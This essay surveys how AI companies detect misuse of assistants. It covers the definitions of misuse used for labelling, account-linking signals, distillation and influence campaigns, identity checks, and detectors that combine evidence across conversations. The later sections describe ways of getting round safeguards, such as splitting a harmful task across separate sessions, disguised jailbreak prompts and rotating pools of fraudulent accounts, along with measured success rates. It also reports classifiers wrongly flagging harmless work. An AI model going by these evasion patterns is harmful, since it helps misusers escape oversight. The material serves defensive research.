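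Evident harmful intent is closer to what most people mean by misuse. It separates a scammer from an intended victim who pastes in the same message to check it. But misusers seldom state their purpose, and some people who describe a harmful one are writing fiction. Reviewers usually have to infer intent from what the person asks next, and they can easily infer too much.

Under a third definition, a misuser is anyone who obtained something harmful, such as a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or a recipe for a toxin, whatever their intent. A reviewer can check this directly in the assistant's answers. The definition also suits subjects like biological weapons, where a company may not want to rely on users' good intentions. But it leaves out people whom the assistant refused, however hard they tried, and people who received only ordinary help. When OpenAI disabled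 the accounts behind a Korean-language malware operation, it found no evidence that its models had given them capabilities beyond what was already public, so many of those accounts might count as ordinary under this definition.

The fourth definition counts an account as a misuser if it belongs to a coordinated operation. Nimmo (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. This kind of enforcement reaches accounts that look ordinary on their own. In one malware case, someone asked the model to debug a web request in the programming language Go, and OpenAI banned every account associated with the operation. The definition misses people who work alone, such as a man stalking a former partner. If investigators wrongly link an operation to a freelancer who fixed one piece of code, the freelancer also gets the same label as the criminals.

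### The same request from two people

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a good test case. A user asks for a working exploit for CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in the popular website-building toolkit React. The flaw can let an attacker run commands on someone else's server.

Suppose two people send that request. One is a security researcher whose employer has asked her to check that its patch works. The other is an intruder who has found an unpatched hospital website. Both say they are testing their own systems, and the assistant gives them both the exploit.

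| Definition | Researcher | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a written policy | ordinary, because the owner authorized the test | misuser, because the owner did not |
| Evident harmful intent | ordinary | ordinary, unless a later request gives the plan away |
| Harmful capability obtained | misuser | misuser |
| Coordinated operation | ordinary | misuser only if investigators link the account to a group |

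Only the written policy reliably separates the two, and it depends on authorization, which neither conversation establishes. Anthropic allows security testing on systems the tester owns or has permission to test. OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond the authorization given. A reviewer who sees only these two requests has no grounds for labelling them differently, so will get one of them wrong.

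Later requests may help identify an intruder, for instance if they ask how to export patient records. But some people both break into companies and collect bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Proof of a bounty payment is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than it seems.

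The person misusing an account may not be its rightful holder. In the same group of cases, an attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organizations with a stolen API key, the code that lets a customer's software connect to an AI model. Because the holder of that account was a victim, reviewers need a separate label for stolen accounts. Otherwise, the classifier will learn to treat the victim's earlier, innocent work as a sign of misuse.

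### What verification changes

Reviewers often can't tell from a conversation whether someone has authorization, so both companies now let security professionals apply for looser safeguards by proving who they are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models do toward verifying who gets access. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares this verification to the identity checks banks make before opening an account.

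In OpenAI's example, the standard version of GPT-5.5 refused to write the React exploit. The same model wrote it for a vetted defender but declined to run it against a live server. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, ran it.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals can apply for the lowest with a government photo ID. The middle tier is for organizations that attack systems with permission. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The highest tier covers tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or any request with stated malicious intent.

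For these customers, a reviewer has to check whether a request fell within what the company had approved for that account on that date. The researcher's exploit is ordinary work if she had the right tier and the owner's permission. Approval also creates new ways to break the rules. A tester approved for internal work who uses that access for a paying client, without the separate approval Anthropic requires, has broken the program's terms even if the client is happy with the work. That belongs with the commercial breaches, but attacking a system outside the contract is much worse.

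A lack of verification is very weak evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, so an unverified professional could easily accumulate many blocked requests. Under Anthropic's usage policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation. If a company labeled verified accounts ordinary and unverified accounts with the same requests abusive, the classifier would mostly learn to distinguish verified from unverified accounts, which would harm students and hobbyists most.

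Verified accounts also help labelers because they contain a lot of work that looks alarming but is mostly legitimate. A classifier needs these examples to avoid treating all exploit code as criminal. Customers may object to this use of their work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI told some verified users it would use their sessions to improve its models and safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing. After complaints, OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, said users could still opt out of model training and that the data would go toward preventing abuse.

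### Where the labels come from

Human reviewers can weigh context and notice when a cover story stops making sense. But they miss misusers whose conversations look ordinary, and they see only the accounts sent to them. They also differ from one another, as the crowd workers on Twitter did. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which people prone to judging themselves harshly labeled significantly more messages harmful than others did. A company that hires reviewers for their sensitivity to abuse may get different labels from one that hires security engineers.

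A language model can apply the written policy to far more accounts than people could read, but it too tends to miss anyone with a plausible cover story. If the labeling model is closely related to the assistant, it may also accept the same stories that led the assistant to help. Kath and colleagues report a more systematic problem in a comparison of older models. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were tuned to follow instructions, labeled too few messages abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, which were further trained on human preferences, labeled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. Newer models may err in either direction, so a company would have to compare its model's labels with careful human ones.

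Letting several models vote on each label reduces some mistakes. Kath and colleagues describe a project on media bias that produced 48,330 labels by majority vote, and classifiers trained on them did about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels. In media bias, however, the evidence is in the text. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the models share, and it can't establish whether the hospital gave permission.

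Past bans are the easiest labels to obtain, since the company already has them. They miss everyone the old system failed to catch, and they include the commercial breaches described above unless someone has recorded a reason for each ban. Some bans are also disputed. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains of losing an account for testing the team's own app. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the story, but a training set built from bans would include that developer as a misuser whether or not it is true.

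Threat investigations produce better evidence, because investigators spend a long time on each case and can often connect accounts to real victims. But they choose cases for their importance, and Anthropic warns that the ones it publishes "aren't typical misuse". A classifier trained only on such cases would detect Russian espionage much better than small rental scams. Investigations also miss operators who are careful enough never to trigger one.

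Outside reports identify some of these people. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) explains that the company linked several accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. In an earlier case, OpenAI worked with Microsoft's threat researchers to disrupt five state-affiliated groups. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials and ways around its safeguards. Such reports miss people who don't boast and whose victims never learn that an AI model was involved. But they often don't depend on the company's own detector, so they can reveal what it overlooks.

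### How a classifier learns the old enforcement

Training a classifier on past bans does more damage than you would expect from the missing cases alone. Suppose a service has 1,000 misusers. Half send scam messages in bulk, and half build malware in small, ordinary-looking pieces. The old system has banned 400 of the scammers and 20 of the malware builders. The company then trains a new classifier, labeling those 420 accounts abusive and all others ordinary.

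The other 480 malware builders go into the training data as ordinary customers, outnumbering the banned ones by 24 to 1. The classifier will probably learn to treat their behavior as a sign of innocence. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the test labels also come from bans. A model that flagged exactly the 420 banned accounts would score 100% for precision and recall, although its true recall would be 42%. A much better model that found all 1,000 misusers would appear to have 580 false positives, and the company might reject it.

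If the company then deploys the first model and reviews only the accounts it flags, next year's bans and training set will look much like last year's. A classifier trained on Twitter's suspensions in November 2016 would have learned to treat all 58 bullies in *Mean Birds* as ordinary users, because Twitter had not yet suspended any of them.

Accounts are banned for different reasons, which makes this worse. If most bans were for signing up from an unsupported region, the classifier could score well just by recognizing foreign internet addresses and payment details. It would then flag harmless customers who were traveling and miss fraudsters in supported regions.

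### A labeling procedure

A company can avoid much of this by having people label a sample of accounts from scratch, using a codebook of written instructions and worked examples. Reviewers should record separately which rule the person broke, which version of the policy it came from, whom the person harmed, what evidence there is of intent, what the assistant provided, and whether investigators have linked the account to others. They should also note any special access the account had and any sign that someone had stolen it. With these details recorded separately, the company doesn't have to choose among the four definitions. It can train one classifier for harm to others and another for commercial breaches, and it won't have to reread every account when the policy changes.

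Two reviewers should label each account without seeing the other's answer or the classifier's score. Suppose they read 200 accounts, and both call 30 of them misusers and 150 ordinary. They disagree on the other 20, and each reviewer calls ten of those accounts misusers. They agree on 90% of accounts, but each has labeled 20% as misusers, so chance would produce agreement of 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Raw agreement is even more misleading when misuse is rare. If each reviewer labeled one account in a hundred as a misuser and they never picked the same one, they would agree on 98% of accounts, and kappa would be slightly below zero.

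Reviewers will resolve some disagreements by talking or improving the codebook, but others will remain because the evidence is missing. The React request belongs in an "uncertain" class until someone learns who owns the server, since forcing a yes or no would add guesses to the training data. The company should still keep uncertain accounts in the test set, because removing the hardest cases would raise the AUC, much as removing the spammers did in *Mean Birds*. It could report the results twice, counting the uncertain accounts first as misusers and then as ordinary users.

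Finally, reviewers need to read a random sample of accounts that no system has flagged. This intrudes on the privacy of people who have almost all done nothing wrong, so the company should remove names and limit who can read the conversations. Without such a sample, though, the company has little idea how many misusers it misses. Suppose it has confirmed 500 misusers among its flagged accounts and has a million unflagged ones. Reviewers read 2,000 of the unflagged accounts and find four misusers, which suggests about 2,000 in the whole million and a recall of 500 out of 2,500, or 20%. Because this estimate is based on only four misusers, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 9% to 48%. Even if the reviewers had found none, there could be as many as 1,500 misusers among the unflagged accounts.

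## Signals an AI company can use in place of followers and retweets

*Mean Birds* used activity, text and network features. An AI company can measure many of the activity features directly and often has far more text from each user than Twitter did, but the network features are harder to replace.

| Feature family | Measured on Twitter | Nearest equivalent on an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Account age | The same |
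| Activity | Number of posts, time between posts | Number of requests, time between requests, hours of use |
| Activity | Lists the user subscribed to | Little beyond the plan and the features in use |
| Text | Words, sentiment, curse words | The user's requests, including text pasted from other people |
| Text | Hashtags and links | Links only |
| Network | Followers, friends, reciprocity | None |
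| Network | Mentions and retweets | None, since a conversation has no audience |
| Network | Centrality | None, unless the company builds a network from other records |
| New | | The model's answers and refusals |
| New | | Tool calls, the steps in which the assistant runs code or operates other software |
| New | | Uploaded files |
| New | | Payment cards, devices and internet addresses |

The signals in the last row are new only to the research, because Twitter had device and address records that outsiders couldn't see. Tool calls may become the most useful addition as assistants do more work by themselves. For example, a user might type only "carry on with the next one" while the assistant tries passwords on one server after another.

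Even features found on both Twitter and an AI service can mean different things on each. Short gaps between posts on Twitter suggested a person posting in a burst, but short gaps between requests to an AI service often mean that a program is sending them, which is how software companies normally use a model. Account age is easy to fake with some patience. Okta, a company that sells login and sign-up software, lists "aging accounts to appear legitimate" among the reasons people register fake ones. Still, Anthropic seems to give age some weight. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), newer accounts can keep a usage cap that the company has lifted for most existing subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

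### Why text matters more here

Text features added little in *Mean Birds*, but boosted trees did well on text alone in Ribeiro and colleagues' study of hateful users. The weak result for text in *Mean Birds* probably came partly from measuring it crudely, by counting things like curse words.

Users of an AI assistant also have more reason than Twitter users to say what they want. A harasser never has to tell Twitter what he is trying to do, but someone who wants a fake bank login page has to ask the assistant for a login page, describe the bank's design, and explain what is wrong with the first attempt. They can split the job into innocent-looking requests, but together those requests still have to produce the page. Most other facts about a single account, such as heavy use at night or a recent sign-up date, are also true of huge numbers of ordinary customers.

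People also show an assistant documents they would never publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) covers two groups of accounts that the company banned for covert propaganda. The Russian group appeared to control a fake research organization, the Social Research Center, and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It used ChatGPT to invent leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators also used it to write reports to their bosses (Huo, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes these internal reports as the main use and adds that in most cases OpenAI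 did not see the operators create campaign material. A classifier that looked only for propaganda might therefore have missed much of the evidence.

The Iranian group wrote as seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 of their articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators asked ChatGPT to improve drafts and prepare pitches to editors, as a freelance writer would. They also drafted internal reports and batches of social media comments. Any one of the journalists' names would look normal, but it would be hard to explain why all seven appeared in one group of accounts. Articles were still appearing in the month of OpenAI's report, so the operation had lasted at least fifteen months, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

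Both groups reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that hide a user's real internet address, and wrote mainly in Russian or Persian. These would be poor features by themselves, since many harmless people write in those languages and use VPNs. Antoniuk does not report how many accounts OpenAI banned or how it connected them, so it's hard to tell how much OpenAI used the text to find the accounts rather than to explain them afterwards.

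Work reports also appear in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Operators who posted criticism of the United States under invented identities used ChatGPT to polish reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. They also asked it for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. A social media manager could have asked for the same code, but would probably not have asked for help with such reports.

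Text can still be a very poor signal of abuse. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to play invented people, producing about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions given to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. Users of the dating apps paid to keep talking and didn't know that about three in four profiles were Claude, but no single exchange revealed this. The operators used other companies' models to suggest replies and make pictures, so no AI provider had all the text. OpenAI had noticed a similar split across providers in October 2025, when a probable Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

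### Building a network without followers

An AI company can build a network by treating each account as a point, or node, and joining two accounts with a line, or edge, when they share something that suggests one operator. Such signals include a payment card, a device, an internet address, nearly identical prompts, or activity that starts and stops at the same times. A group of accounts joined directly or through other accounts is a cluster.

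Some shared details are much stronger evidence than others that accounts are connected. Okta examined sign-ups at an AI video service that offered free trials and found over 105,000 automated attempts from 251 internet addresses, an average of more than 400 each. Some sign-ups used disposable email domains such as dakaka.org, which few real customers would share. However, the most common domain was qq.com, a popular Chinese email service, and sharing it is no more evidence of a connection than sharing gmail.com.

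A simple way to allow for this is to weight each link by how rare the shared item is:

weight = log₁₀(N / n)

N is the number of accounts on the service and n is the number that have the item. On a service with a million accounts, a card used by two of them has a weight of log₁₀(500,000), or 5.7. An address used by 2,000 accounts has a weight of 2.7. When two accounts share several items, the company can add the weights and draw an edge if the total passes a threshold. Adding the weights assumes that the signals are independent, and they often aren't. Colleagues who share an office network also tend to work the same hours, so counting both would make the link look stronger than it is.

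The threshold matters because links chain together. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares a device with a third, all three are in the same cluster even though the first and third share nothing directly. With a low threshold, a few widely shared addresses could join most of the service's accounts into one useless cluster.

### Five accounts that look better apart

Suppose a million-account service has these five accounts among its customers. All five use the same VPN address, as do 1,995 others.

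| Account | Opened | Requests per day | Main use | Card | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 3 | 22 | Translating an apartment listing | X | P |
| 2 | March 3 | 31 | Answering people who ask about apartments | X | Q |
| 3 | March 5 | 14 | Drafting a rental contract | X | R |
| 4 | March 6 | 18 | Coding a web page that takes a deposit | Y | R |
| 5 | March 9 | 27 | Reminding people to pay their deposits | Y | S |

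A reviewer who opened any one of these accounts would find routine work that looks legitimate. The threshold for joining two accounts is 4, so the VPN address, with a weight of 2.7, cannot join them by itself. Card X has a weight of 5.5 and joins accounts 1, 2 and 3. Card Y and device R each have a weight of 5.7. Card Y joins accounts 4 and 5, and device R joins accounts 3 and 4, which puts all five accounts in one cluster.

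The reviewer can now read them together. The page in account 4 takes deposits for a single one-bedroom apartment, and account 5 has sent twelve people a link to that page. Asking twelve strangers for a deposit on the same apartment looks very much like a rental scam.

Averaging the accounts' scores would not have revealed this, because if a classifier gave each account a score of 0.1, the average would also be 0.1. GraphSAGE, which combines the features of an account's neighbors, could also miss it because every neighbor here looks ordinary. The company needs features of the cluster as a whole, such as the number of accounts per card, the days between the first and last sign-up, and what a reviewer or language model finds when reading the conversations as one history.

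Now suppose the five accounts belong to a small rental agency. The manager told everyone to sign up in the same week, two departments each have a company card, and two employees share a laptop. The office sends its traffic through a commercial VPN. The cards, devices and address produce the same edges with the same weights, and the work is the same too. The only difference is that the twelve people are renting twelve apartments, each with its own payment page. OpenAI tells customers not to share an account and to have anyone else sign up separately, so an agency that followed this advice would create the cluster.

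A university can look suspicious on a larger scale. Thousands of students may reach the internet through one campus address, and if three hundred of them pasted in the same assignment the night before it was due, the company would see a burst of nearly identical prompts from one place. A closer look would show that most students had their own cards and devices and asked about different things the rest of the week. Links like these are therefore evidence that accounts belong together, but the company needs separate evidence that the accounts are being used for harm to avoid punishing people for their links to colleagues and classmates.

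### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes real clusters of accounts in unusual detail. It reports that three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The average is only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use.

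A student or consultant could easily write a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. But variations of one such prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was spreading the load to gain speed and reliability and avoid detection. If so, this reduced the traffic from each account but left a pattern in the timing.

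Moonshot's activity was harder to recognize as one operation because it came from hundreds of accounts of different types. Anthropic connected it to the company through request metadata (technical information sent with a request) that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and other technical traces, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Much of this evidence shows who ran the accounts, but not necessarily how Anthropic first noticed them.

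Anthropic responded by building classifiers for distillation traffic and tools for finding coordinated accounts. It shared technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened checks on the programs for students, security researchers and startups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Genuine students would have used the same student program, so the campus problem arises in practice.

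By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger campaigns. The largest, Alibaba's, had over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. For four cases, the report gives enough figures to estimate how busy each account was, assuming the operators divided the work evenly.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 860 |
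| Zhipu, one extraction process | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

A limit on daily use might have caught the Alibaba and Zhipu accounts, although software companies legitimately send that many requests. It would not have caught Xiaomi's, at 13 exchanges per account a day. Moonshot's average is less certain, but it would be about 46 a day if the same 5,380 accounts carried all of the company's more than 23 million exchanges with Claude from May to July. Even an enthusiastic individual could reach that number, so a company has to find the cluster of accounts to detect campaigns like these.

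A cluster of accounts can carry traffic from several operators, because many misusers rent access from resellers. In February, Anthropic described one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to a second pool, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

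Okta looked at a smaller reseller called Poison Claude, which offered cheap access by exploiting free credits on new cloud accounts. It sent each customer's request through an account from its pool without showing the customer which one. A misconfigured page revealed 872 active users. One account in such a pool may contain some requests from a student trying to save money and some from a criminal, with the rest of each person's requests scattered across other accounts. This breaks the main assumption of an account-level classifier, that the text in one account is evidence about one person. A classifier can probably still detect the reseller, but it will be hard to use for assessing individual customers.

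Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization before acting, so that it can ban them together. This seems sensible, since banning single accounts left the rest of a pool working. The cases are good evidence that linking signals can work, but not of how often, because neither disclosure gives a detection rate. The 24,000 accounts in the February cases are only the ones Anthropic found, and the company does not estimate how many it missed or how many innocent accounts it caught. The rise from 16 million exchanges to 151 million could reflect more distillation, better detection or both. OpenAI's influence reports have the same limitation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian cluster, but finding one more is little help in estimating how many operations went unnoticed.

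### Identity checks and limits on cards and devices

A company can also ask users for evidence it doesn't already have. According to Okta, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would verify some new accounts through Persona, an identity-checking company. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic may request verification when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or as part of other safety measures.

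Anthropic at first presented its ID checks partly as a way to spare people a ban. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) gives no figures, but cites a spokesperson as saying that the policy effective July 8 applied to a small subset of users whose accounts were flagged but not banned. By September, Anthropic described a stricter use. Its systems can require identification if they detect signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that fail to provide it.

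An identity check makes mass registration harder, because someone with 5,000 accounts needs many convincing identities. It is much less useful for judging a single user, because a scammer can have a valid passport, and an innocent person may have an expired one or not want to send a face scan to a company. A failed check is therefore better evidence when the account already belongs to a suspicious cluster. Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who people are, which appears to rule out using nationality as a general feature in an abuse classifier.

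Some users suspect that nationality matters anyway. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost access after submitting Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes Anthropic's rules as based on where users are and who owns their company, so a Russian citizen living in a supported country should be eligible. The same article mentions some users who lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport and others who kept theirs. Outsiders can't tell whether the passport was the reason without knowing where these people were or what else they had done.

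Limits on devices and cards are simpler. OpenAI lets a customer use one account on several devices and sets no fixed maximum, though it warns that "usage limits may apply" depending on activity and plan. A company could also cap the number of accounts opened with one card or device. With a cap of three accounts per card, the operators of 24,000 accounts would need at least 8,000 cards. But card numbers can be easy to get. The first Alibaba pool paid with virtual cards, whose numbers exist only electronically, and other resellers used stolen ones. A cap of two accounts per card would also block the third employee at the rental agency.

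Okta instead recommends passkeys, which replace a password with a cryptographic key that the user unlocks on a device. It has not yet seen passkeys in any of the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks. But Okta sells this technology, and fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while most services accept a password.

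## Adding up evidence across an account's conversations

Once a company knows which conversations belong to one person, it still has to assess them together. Many safeguards judge each conversation separately, so they miss distributed misuse, in which someone spreads a harmful task over many conversations that each look harmless alone. To catch it, a company needs a stateful detector, which keeps evidence about an account from one conversation to the next.

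An assistant usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a person can split a harmful task across several conversations and combine the answers. In *Magnet*, Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman measured how much this helps a misuser. In 1,080 runs, they gave nine models the same two harmful tasks in one message, over several messages in one conversation, or in separate conversations. A run counted as a success if the combined results met at least half of the researchers' criteria. The average success rate was 18.7% for one message, 26% for several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% for separate conversations. Splitting the task up made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

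*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly, and about half when the researchers split each question into queries that looked harmless. Llama Guard 3, Meta's small filter model, had an AUC of only 0.60 at recognizing such queries one at a time, and training it on the same kind of misuse raised this to 0.76. Similar training brought it to 0.89 on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules and tend to look odd even in isolation.

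The harmless queries in this test came from similar questions that models answer freely, so the filter couldn't rely on the topic. That makes 0.76 a better result than it sounds. But the same program produced both the training and test queries, and a company would rarely know its misusers' habits so well.

### What a score for one message can do

Most ways of combining evidence start from a score for each message, and there are better scorers than a small filter. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialized filters with general models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 disguised versions. GPT-4 detected about 87% of the harmful prompts, plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. LLM Guard, one of the specialized filters,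 recognized many known disguises but caught no more than about 3% of plainly harmful questions in any category, apparently because it had learned to recognize jailbreaks but very little about harmful content.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also answered up to 30% of the prompts it had itself classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate scoring step can therefore add protection even when the same model does both the scoring and the answering.

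These models are old now, and Mariaccia and colleagues could not test the monitors that large AI companies run in-house. Newer scorers are probably better, but no scorer can find evidence that isn't in the message. For example, a request to translate an apartment listing should get a low score no matter who sends it.

Even with a small error rate, false flags also build up over an account's life. If a scorer wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless messages, an ordinary user who sends 400 of them will have about six flagged. These mistakes often concern the same subject. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Someone who plays every week would keep collecting false flags, and a detector that treated repetition as proof of abuse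 would give that innocent person a higher and higher score.

### Averages, maximums and running totals

Averaging an account's message scores is the simplest way to judge the account, but it works badly. It ignores persistence, since twenty messages that each score 0.5 have the same average as one. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that this also holds for any weighted average. Ordinary use lowers the average further, to 0.025 if the account also has 380 messages that score zero.

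Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, because harmless messages can't lower the highest score. But the chance of a false flag grows with the number of messages. If the false positive rate were 1.5% per message and mistakes were independent, an ordinary user with ten messages would have a 14% chance of at least one false flag. With 400 messages, the chance would be 99.8%. A company that banned accounts based on their maximum score would therefore be most likely to wrongly ban its most active users.

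Corll starts from the maximum and adds something for persistence and variety:

score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages that match a suspicious pattern + 0.15 × number of additional kinds of pattern

The system flags a conversation at 0.7 or above. Four messages that all score 0.5 for the same kind of pattern give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, which is enough for a flag. If only one message in four matches, and scores 0.3, the result is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41. (The full formula has two further bonuses, for scores that keep rising and for near-identical messages in a row.)

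The formula flagged 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and 1.2% of 10,066 ordinary ones. However, Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from phrases in a collection of known jailbreaks. The formula flagged none of the attacks in two other collections, in which the attackers used innocuous language.

The formula is meant for single conversations and would need changes to score an account, because the share of suspicious messages shrinks as the user sends more ordinary ones. The four messages that scored 0.95 by themselves would score only 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.04 ≈ 0.52 in an account with 100 messages.

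A running total copes better with this. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from the 1950s:

new total = old total + message score − baseline, or zero if that is negative

The baseline is the average score in ordinary conversations. Suppose it is 0.1 and the alarm goes off at 1. A message that scores 0.3 adds 0.2, so five in a row set off the alarm, although none of them is alarming and their average is only 0.3. (SafeDream first converts each score to log-odds, but the arithmetic is the same.)

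Yan and colleagues apply this within one conversation. Over a long account history, the baseline is harder to choose. If it equals the ordinary average, chance variation will eventually push almost any account's total over the alarm level. A slightly higher baseline prevents this by letting the total fall during normal use, but it would also erase the evidence of misuse spread thinly over several months.

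### The latest messages or the most suspicious ones

Reducing messages to numbers discards their content, which may be what connects them. A company can instead give a model a selection of the account's messages and ask it to judge them together. The obvious choice is a window of the most recent messages. Brown and colleagues tried windows of fewer than 100 queries, the most their classifier could read at once. This worked when about half of a misuser's queries were harmful but failed when most were ordinary. A programmer who sends 50 messages a day would push anything suspicious out of such a window within two days, and someone who knew about the window could do this deliberately.

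Current models can read far longer texts, so a company might give one an account's whole history. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this on two sets of scenarios, one in which ordinary traffic diluted the attack and another that included attacks visible only across sessions. A model that received the complete log lost about half its recall on the second set, much like a judge that read one session at a time, even though the log fitted easily within the model's limit. When the same model received only the 50 fragments that a ranking program scored as most telling, its recall held up. Each set had only 54 scenarios, and Azarafrooz tested only Claude models. The prompts were first drafts, so better instructions might narrow the gap.

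Brown and colleagues built a similar buffer for accounts. A scorer rates how harmful each new query is, and the system keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring queries from the account's whole history. After each new query, a second model reads the buffer, ordered from most to least harmful, and decides whether the user is misusing the service. If so, the system refuses further requests.

The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries. It raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The much smaller Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, even though it, unlike the larger model, had been trained on this kind of misuse. This is probably because recognizing a plan in 30 separate queries takes general reasoning, which a small filter mostly lacks. Even at an AUC of 0.86, an ordinary user would score higher than a misuser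 in about one of every seven pairs, and the detector still produced many more false positives when harmful queries were a small share of the total.

How well a buffer works also depends on the scorer that fills it. Suppose an account has ten harmful queries among 400, and the scorer has an AUC of 0.76. If harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves of the same width, only about three of the ten harmful queries will reach a buffer of 30. Harmless queries will fill the other 27 or so places. A good model might recognize the plan from three harmful queries, but it could easily miss it if the most revealing query scored too low to reach the buffer.

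### A list of what the account has obtained

*Magnet* tracks which parts of an attack an account has obtained, rather than ranking messages. Isak and Dressman have experts break each kind of attack into the parts a person would need. After every session, a model reads only the assistant's answers and records a row with a 1 for each part the assistant supplied and a 0 for each it did not. The system combines this row with the account's earlier rows using logical OR, so a part stays marked 1 once any session has supplied it. It flags the account once it has a chosen share of the parts of any attack.

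Suppose experts list four parts for a fake bank website: a login page in the bank's style, a form that saves what visitors type, an email to customers, and instructions for putting the site online. The company sets the threshold at 75%.

| Session | Row for the session | Account's row after OR | Share of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 75% |

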